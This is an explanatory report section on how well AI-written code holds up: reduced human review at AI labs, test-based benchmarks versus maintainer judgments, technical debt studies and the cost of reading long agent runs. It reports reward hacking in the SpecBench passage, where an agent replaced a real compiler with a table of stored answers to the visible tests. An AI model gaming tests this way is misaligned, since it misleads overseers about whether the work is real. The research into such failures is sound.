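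AI laboratories have moved further from reading code line by line, according to their employees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Google adds that its engineers approve it. Bodkin and colleagues also describe a July 2026 document in which Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, sets out steps of AI adoption and places Anthropic on the third, moving towards the fourth. On the third step, automatic reviews and controls on agents' inputs guard against mistakes, and people intervene only for exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents, which may number in the thousands.

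Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. One of its employees described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as "roon" said staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. He said people were still reading the code one or two model generations ago.

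These remarks by individuals do not give the share of laboratory code that a person reviews. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents write. Both companies report how often people intervene in agents' work, but a person can intervene because a test failed, without reading any of the code.

### Whether people need to read every line

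Some companies have deliberately stopped human review. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request.

Developers at the company in He and colleagues' study could read all the changed code, but it would take a lot of time. The average developer there changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. If the developers shared the reading equally, at Smart Bear's careful pace of 400 lines an hour, reading all the changed code once would have taken each of them about three hours a week in early 2025 and seven in April 2026. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey already spends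 six to ten hours a week on review. Sharing the reading this way would not work for a change as large as the Bun port.

The argument for reading less is that a reviewer's attention does more good on some changes than on others. A reviewer with four hours for 40 changes has six minutes for each. If automatic checks alone decide on 30 routine changes, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each of the other ten. Research on code review from before agents gives this argument some support, since it never firmly established that more review leads to fewer defects after release. A reviewer who approves a change after a glance delays it and is recorded as having reviewed it, but probably finds very little.

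This approach works only if somebody can tell in advance which changes are routine. The undersized storage block in the Bun port, for example, would have looked harmless to anyone sorting changes by risk. The approach also relies on AI reviewers to find what a person would have found in the changes that people skip.

One argument against skipping review is that the person who submits agent-written code may not have read it. Someone who writes code by hand has at least thought about each line before the reviewer sees it. When an agent writes the code and the reviewer approves it without comment, nobody may have read it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. Interviewees used to rely partly on the author's record to decide how closely to read a change. One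 said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

People also use review to learn how a system works, which they need to know when it fails. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and propose audits in which staff must explain the work they accepted. The survey evidence that review has already lost this function is weak, because 43% of respondents said it had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase and 38% disagreed. A gradual loss of understanding would be hard to detect with any of the measures above, because it causes trouble only when somebody has to change or repair code that no one understands.

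The evidence supports choosing what to read more than it supports approving everything quickly. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide beforehand which pull requests can skip human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and track the code that people no longer read. Their data show why depth needs its own target: people still reviewed 68% of the company's pull requests in 2026, but left a written comment on fewer than a third of those.

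## Code that passes its tests and is rejected by maintainers

A team that reviews fewer code changes depends more on its tests. Benchmarks offer the best evidence on how far passing tests can replace a reviewer's approval, because tests alone decide the score and people can check the results afterwards.

### How a test-based grader decides

SWE-bench Verified, long the most cited benchmark of this kind, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a fault that somebody reported and a developer later fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and submits a code change, or patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only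 if it passes every test.

A grader like this can accept a bad patch or reject a good one, because a developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix and the benchmark applies them to whatever fix an agent produces.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of bad patches that pass their tests. The task was to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Django's own fix converts the password to text first. The tests try only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion also passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues used AI models to write extra tests for such cases and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from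 78.8% to 62.2%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developer's fix. Both figures are imprecise measures of the share of bad patches, because different behaviour can be acceptable and AI-written tests can be too strict.

Developers' tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that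 uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that nobody had asked the agent for. For example, one fix to SymPy, a mathematics library, had dealt with three reported faults, but the agent saw the description of only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Models can also pass overly strict tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered the required parameter from Django's release notes.

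OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, five engineers examined each of those, and they judged 249 to be broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, gave that diagnosis for 4.1% of tasks.

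### METR's maintainer study

Better tests would reduce both errors, but maintainers, who decide what enters a project, also judge things that tests rarely cover. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from a small side check, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the grader.

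The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. METR also removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this figure as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The grader's scores need no correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

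Before the correction, the average pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If g is the pass rate and m is the acceptance rate, both in percent, then

g − m = 34.9

g − m / 0.68 = 24.2

and so m is about 22.7 and g about 57.6.

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept |
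|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 57.6% | 22.7% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI rate divided by human rate | 57.6% | 33.4% |

Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the correction. They would reject the other 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

The correction uses a baseline of only 47 human patches, and the published error margins leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 percentage points. The existence of the gap is much more certain than its size, because it would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of human patches.

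Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are as likely to unfairly reject a sound AI patch as a sound human one. That could be wrong in either direction. Maintainers may have accepted some human patches more readily because they recognised them as already merged into their projects, but some of the human patches they rejected may really fall short of today's standards. Maintainers judged around 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to a merge, so the disagreements were mostly about finishing touches. When METR counted every AI patch that reached that 80% mark as a success, the uncorrected gap was still 23.8 points.

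METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found that the grader had wrongly rejected valid work on one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's check was small and not random, and the audit concentrated on problems that a model kept failing. If maintainers would accept a fifth of the failed patches, the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12, but the share of passing patches they reject would stay the same.

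### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting code: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Code quality includes style and the project's own conventions, which matter partly because untidy code makes later work harder. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the study as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors, which the maintainers found after the tests had missed them.

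The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

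Some of the maintainers' requirements could be written as tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned requests from real code reviews into 303 repair tasks, each with one test for the fault and another for the reviewer's requirement. In one review, a contributor to Pydantic, a library that checks data, had added the requested feature by changing a public interface. The change would have passed a test of the feature alone but broken other people's programs. Of the 644 patches that fixed the fault, 221 (34%) still violated the reviewer's requirement, which the agents had been given in writing. The rate in ordinary work may be lower, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a natural fix could violate the requirement.

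For its FrontierCode benchmark, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers define what they would merge in their own projects. The benchmark combines tests with written criteria, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition claims that its own benchmark has a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

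### How far the result extends

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after review. The agents might have fixed many of the rejected patches if a maintainer had asked. But the first submission is what matters to a team deciding how much review it needs, because someone has to read it and request the changes.

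The review was also less realistic because the maintainers had no continuous integration, the service that normally runs tests and style checks on every change, and the problems came from old versions of the code. Four people can't represent open-source maintainers in general. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences could reflect the projects' standards or the individual reviewers' strictness.

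Much stronger models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, pointed out that with capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall would soon close. The study offers only weak evidence on whether the gap is closing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error. On the time-horizon measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, though both figures extrapolate from a narrow range of task lengths.

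The patches were also small, with the human fixes in the sample changing about 17 lines on average, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered longer work, using 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines. Fifteen tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and considered none of the patches ready to merge.

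| Problem found by METR staff | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or incomplete | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One of the passing patches added a function for cutting text without splitting an emoji. It worked, but it didn't use a counting function the library already had, repeated unnecessary checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average estimate for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, a third of the average time a developer had taken to complete a task from scratch.

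Four patches are too few to show that acceptance falls as changes get longer, even though it drops from 39% to zero between the two studies. If each patch had a 39% chance of acceptance, reviewers would still reject all four about one time in seven. The studies also applied different standards, since the earlier one counted missing tests as a fault and the later one did not. Ignoring missing tests wouldn't have made any of the four patches acceptable, however, because each had at least two other problems.

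### SpecBench and larger programs

Agents now write programs far longer than the changes in either METR study. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build from written specifications. The reference versions, which show that each task is possible, range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to 110,000 for the core of an operating system. No maintainer could review hundreds of such programs, so the benchmark instead compares results on two sets of tests.

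The agent can see and run the validation tests, which check each feature separately. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine the same features. In a database program, validation tests might join two tables, group some rows and filter the groups, each in its own test, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, so a correct program should pass both sets. The result is

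gap = share of validation tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible validation tests whatever the size of the program, but the gap between their visible and hidden test scores grew with size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, from a program that passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide into independent pieces.

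More capable models had smaller gaps between their validation and held-out scores, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that weak and strong models did about equally well on the validation tests, but strong models did much better on the held-out ones. The agents included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

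### Deliberate exploits and incomplete programs

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. The clearest came from an agent that had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its submission returned the stored result whenever it recognised a program, and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. Training a model on the same kind of score could similarly favour exploits over real solutions.

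Most of the gap came from incomplete programs. In one database, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had produced. The program passed all the validation tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code contained no trick to pass the tests. The gap's link with model capability also suggests incompleteness rather than cheating, since weaker models find it harder to design a large program but aren't obviously better at cheating.

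Any reviewer who opened the fake compiler would probably recognise a table of stored answers. The database code is harder to judge because each part looks reasonable by itself, as with the delocalized defects in Baum and colleagues' experiment.

Adding more visible tests only sometimes narrows the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler task. A small gap also doesn't prove that the code is good, since a program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero.

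Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for an unrelated project, under what they describe as continuous human supervision. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 C programs in the established test suite its developers had relied on. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the validation tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the lost points came from invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject these, but this one accepted them without a warning. The established suite contained only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler would reject invalid ones.

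## Maintenance costs that a passing test does not measure

A program can do everything its users want and still be hard to change. The ISO 25010 standard defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a program to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new needs. A change that works now but makes later changes harder creates technical debt, which is the extra work those later changes will take. Maintainers in METR's study rejected some working patches for poor code quality, but a rejection doesn't show how much extra work the code would have caused later.

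### A function copied instead of reused

Suppose the shop whose order download broke on commas also offers a download of its customer list. Somebody fixed the comma problem there long ago by putting quotation marks around each value. The agent that repairs the order download doesn't find that function and writes its own:

```python
# customers.py, already in the project
def csv_field(value):
    return '"' + value + '"'

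# orders.py, added by the agent
def quote_name(name):
    return '"' + name + '"'
```

In this example, an agent writes its own copy of `csv_field` for the order download instead of calling the original, which the customer download uses. Both functions work for "Smith, John", but fail if the name contains a quotation mark, which the CSV format requires programs to write twice. A year later, Robert "Bob" Lee opens an account and the customer download breaks. A programmer corrects `csv_field` and the tests pass, but the order download stays broken until the programmer finds the second copy and corrects it too. If the agent had called `csv_field`, one correction would have repaired both downloads.

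No test of the original fix could have revealed this, because the copied function and the reused one produce identical files. A reviewer would have seen a short, correct function in the diff, but not the function it duplicates, which was in a file outside the diff. Even a reviewer who remembered the older function could not have known how much extra work the copy would cause, because that depends on how often people change the code later. He and colleagues acknowledge that the flat revert rates at the company they studied don't measure this work either.

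Some reviewers look beyond the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments by people on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. One reviewer, for example, recommended a function that already existed in an untouched file. The odds of such a comment were about 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and the pattern was similar for human pull requests. Farrag's automatic method misses many references, so the true share is probably higher. The method also can't measure how often reviewers should have pointed to existing code but didn't.

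### Static measures and the Cursor study

Static measures describe code without running it. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and cognitive complexity adds a penalty for nested conditions. Other measures count duplicated lines or code smells, which are patterns that tend to make code hard to understand, such as very long functions. A computer can apply these measures to thousands of projects, but they only record features that usually make maintenance harder and don't measure the extra work itself.

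The largest effects come from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the researcher who led the study of the company. The paper studies Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compares the change in 806 open-source projects after they added Cursor configuration files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with the change over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted Cursor. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

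| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. The additional warnings and complexity remained. The analysis adjusted for codebase size, so growth alone should not explain these increases. The effect on duplication could be zero. The tool usually did not count repeated blocks shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens, so it would have missed the copied function in the shop's code.

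A further statistical model linked higher complexity and more warnings to fewer added lines in later months, from which He and colleagues conclude that technical debt slows projects down. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that complexity increased, because a project may add less code after a burst of work if it has finished what it set out to build. The projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and a configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. Many projects in the comparison group probably used other AI tools, and the models of that period were much weaker than today's.

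Other static evidence adds little so far. Several analyses found more duplicated code as AI assistants spread, but that trend doesn't show that the assistants caused it. One of these analyses came from GitClear, which sells software analytics and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021 and to compare the two versions on 110 static measures. They have not yet published results.

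### The same task on agent code and human code

Another way to measure maintainability is to compare later work built on agent code with the same work built on human code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using problems from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They removed the bodies of the relevant functions from each project and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests that the original code passed and did not already solve the benchmark problem. The same agent then attempted that problem twice, starting once from its own version and once from the developers' original.

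All four models had usable results for 406 problems. Converting the published percentages into counts gives the following totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |
| All attempts (1,624) | 832 (51.2%) | 743 (45.8%) |

Agents solved 5.5 percentage points fewer problems on agent code, although GPT-5 had no net loss. The drop was larger for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does (8.2 points), than for bug fixes (4.1 points). Seventy of the 89 lost solutions came from SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks spread over more files. That benchmark is weak evidence, since OpenAI's engineers judged a third of its public tasks to be broken. Each agent also tried each problem only once from each starting point, so the smaller differences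 may be due to chance.

Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases in which the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, to see whether static measures of the rewritten functions could predict which one. Two measures of complexity and two of size did not predict this. Changes the agent had made to how the code handled invalid input or errors were a better predictor. Where it had made such changes, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

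For example, the original function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. If no existing test tries a missing value, both versions pass. They can also have almost the same length and number of paths, so their complexity scores, which summarise the code's structure rather than its behaviour, barely differ. The difference matters only when a later change relies on the error.

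The experiment also limited how much the program's structure could affect the result. The agent had to fill in existing functions with fixed names and inputs, so it couldn't divide the program badly and had less room to duplicate code than in ordinary work. The result doesn't show that complexity is harmless. Error handling doesn't explain most of the loss. When an AI model traced failures in cases where error handling had changed, it attributed only about a fifth of them directly to the changed behaviour.

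### Failing tests passed on to the next task

Agent code can hinder later work because it is hard to build on or because it is already broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They assembled 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agents' own. The study covered five coding systems with two models each, for 1,996 pairs of attempts.

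Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code, and the gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The gap was much larger when success also required the tests from earlier tasks to pass:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's code |
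|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Some of the gap in the middle row follows from the definition, because the agent could succeed only by fixing a fault that nobody had asked it to fix. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often in those cases. One agent had to write a function that reads a patch from text. It split the text into lines and lost the line-ending characters. When the next task required similar behaviour elsewhere, the agent reused the faulty step and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, it used their correct method and passed.

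Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt consists mainly of failing tests, not code that is harder to maintain. They advise teams to run the tests from earlier tasks after every change, and say teams need not review agents' code for style or structure to protect later work. The advice to run earlier tests is well supported. The agents in the experiment could not see the tests they had broken, but a team normally keeps such tests in the project, where an agent can run them.

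The advice about review goes further than the evidence. The projects had a median of only 1,744 lines of Python, the original changes had a median of 17 lines, and each sequence ended after three tasks. Duplication may take longer than that to cause trouble. Where the agent's code passed all earlier tests, agents still solved the new task itself 1.4 points less often than on the developers' code, with a 95% interval from a 4.0-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. Patel and colleagues' models lost 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, also when working from agent code that passed its existing tests. That loss is within the interval, so the two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

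Code can also pass its tests for some time before a problem appears. In one project, the developers had made an old function name available throughout a file so that the program would run on a newer version of Python. The agent changed only the places where the task needed the name. Its code passed the tests for two tasks, but later code from the project's history used the old name elsewhere, and eight of ten tests then failed. A reviewer who knew how the file was likely to grow might have objected to the fix.

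*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger pieces of work, averaging 570 changed lines, in seven open-source projects. Agents scored over 80% when each piece started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they had to keep building on their own code. The score is based on the share of required new behaviour that works, with a penalty for breaking old behaviour. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while faults in existing features accumulated. The results do not establish that complexity or duplication caused the lower scores, and some of the drop may come from the difficulty of keeping track of a much longer run.

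### When people take over AI-assisted code

In the experiments above, agents did the later work. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had people do it, and found no maintenance penalty for code written with AI assistance. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

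The second group took about the same time whether or not the first developer had used AI. Borg and colleagues scored the group's finished code with CodeHealth, which is based on more than 25 code smells, and found no significant difference in quality. There were hints that the score was slightly higher when the first developer was a habitual AI user. In the first phase, developers who used AI assistants finished in a median of 31% less time.

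This experiment is the most direct evidence on human maintenance, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Random allocation makes it unlikely that the second group's skills explain the result. However, only about half of the 151 participants took part in that phase, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The lead author works for CodeScene, which developed CodeHealth, but completion time does not depend on the CodeHealth score.

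The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants used tools that suggested code or answered questions, but still had to assemble a solution themselves. The finding supports the view that AI assistance need not harm maintainability when a developer stays closely involved. It is much weaker evidence about changes that an agent writes alone and nobody reads. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agent code but decided that recruiting enough developers was impractical.

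The result is also compatible with the Cursor study. Borg and colleagues had everyone add the same feature, whereas Cursor users could add as many features as they liked. Each feature may have been about as easy to maintain as before, while the project may have become more complex because its developers took on more work and had less time to tidy up the code.

### Whether cheap rewriting makes debt matter less

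Technical debt is expensive partly because programmers' time is expensive. If an agent can find both copies of a function or rewrite a tangled module for a few dollars, a team might reasonably accept untidy code now and pay to clean it up only if it causes trouble. A simple model shows how far this argument goes:

expected cost of debt = n × (h × c + p × L)

Technical debt in code that passes its tests can make later changes slower and more likely to introduce unnoticed defects. Suppose ten later changes each take an extra hour at $100, and each has an extra 5% chance of introducing a defect that costs $2,000. Each change then adds $100 in labor and $100 in expected losses, so the debt costs $2,000. If agents cut the cost of an hour's work by 95%, to $5, the total falls only to $1,050, because the expected loss from defects stays the same. If cheaper work also leads the team to make twice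 as many changes, the total rises to $2,100.

Agents' work can be cheap. In Deng and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $88 per project, or roughly $6 per piece of work. The Bun port cost far less than Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that h may be small for agents. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used only about 3% more tokens on its own code than on the developers' code.

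The same results show why maintenance remains a problem even when agents can do it for little money. Agents succeeded less often on their own code, and when some earlier tests failed at the start, they almost never finished with all of them passing. In Deng and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed only about 12% of the pieces that cost $6 each, and letting agents retry at length did not consistently improve scores. The savings may also be smallest in old code, where technical debt has had the most time to build up. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found that AI's effect on output was small and not statistically significant in older repositories.

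Patel and colleagues' experiment in effect tested rewriting by agents, which replaced working functions with new ones that passed the same tests. On average, the replacements were slightly worse to build on than the originals. A team that rewrites code to remove technical debt can therefore introduce differences in behaviour that its tests don't cover. Users found regressions in Bun even though its tests had over a million assertions.

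Someone also has to decide whether the rewrite is acceptable, and reading it takes as long as ever. Relying on quick rewrites makes the most sense for small programs with thorough tests, where a mistake would do little harm. In a large shared codebase, reusing `csv_field` from the start still takes less work than having an agent search for its copies later.

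## What people find when they read a long agent run

Tests and code review examine what an agent hands over, so somebody has to read the trajectory to learn how the agent produced it. Most of the evidence on what readers find comes from studies in which people read hundreds of runs and marked the mistakes, usually to create an answer key for testing AI reviewers.

### The length of the record

Most of the text in a typical run comes from tools. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 runs in which agents searched the web and gave a wrong answer. The average run had 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, that is nearly 50,000 words, or more than three hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

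Three-quarters of those tokens were tool output, such as the text of web pages. A reader who skipped it could read the agent's reasoning in about 45 minutes, but would have to trust the agent's account of what the pages contained. That is risky, because trusting unverified sources is one of the common mistakes Liang and colleagues found.

Shorter runs take less time to review, especially when the reader already knows which steps to check. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three annotators, each with more than ten years' experience in data science, took an average of about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-analysis run. They only had to check steps that an AI model had already flagged as wrong. For unaided annotation, the paper cites an earlier estimate of about two hours per run on SWE-bench, whose tasks would take an experienced engineer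 about an hour.

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of working hours. The team hired a company to produce 850 recordings of computer work that people had checked thoroughly. Each took 7.15 hours of work, with 4 hours spent designing and recording the task and 3.15 hours on review. The recordings averaged about 12 minutes, so review took roughly 16 times as long as the recording itself. That includes several rounds of review, and one person reading once would be quicker.

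Even after that much review, reviewers had concerns about 327 of the 850 recordings that nobody could resolve, so the team dropped those recordings as examples of success. This happened even though the people who made the recordings were following instructions they had written themselves.

One of the recordings, with 115 steps in two graphics programs, shows why the work is slow. The team paired it with an instruction that called for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports the image. Every step after the drawing looks competent, so a reader who has forgotten the exact wording of the instruction will find nothing wrong.

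### Agreement on success and on the source of failure

To find out how reliable readers are, researchers give the same run to two or more people who work separately, and count how often they agree. The plain percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers judge 100 runs and each calls 90 of them failures. Even if they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 82 runs, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa corrects for this:

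kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two readers agree on 92 runs, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more readers.

People agree well on whether a run succeeded. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had graduate students judge whether agents had completed long desktop tasks, such as repeating a user's usual food order. For three of the agents, a second person independently judged 30% of the runs, and kappa was 0.77, 0.86 and 0.88. The agent with a kappa of 0.86 nearly always failed, so the two judges would have agreed on about 90% of its runs by chance. They agreed on 98.6%.

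The readers had a list of requirements for each task and marked each one as passed or failed, which must have helped them agree. Two readers can also agree and both be wrong, since they can overlook the same detail.

People agree much less on where a failed run went wrong. For Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer science students read failed runs with an average of 156 steps. They knew that each run had failed, and looked for the root-cause step, defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which the agents never repaired. At least two students read each of 294 runs, which gives 310 pairs of answers. Converting the published percentages into counts gives this distribution:

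| Distance between the two chosen steps | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same step | 125 | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 31 | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 36 | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 118 | 38.1% |

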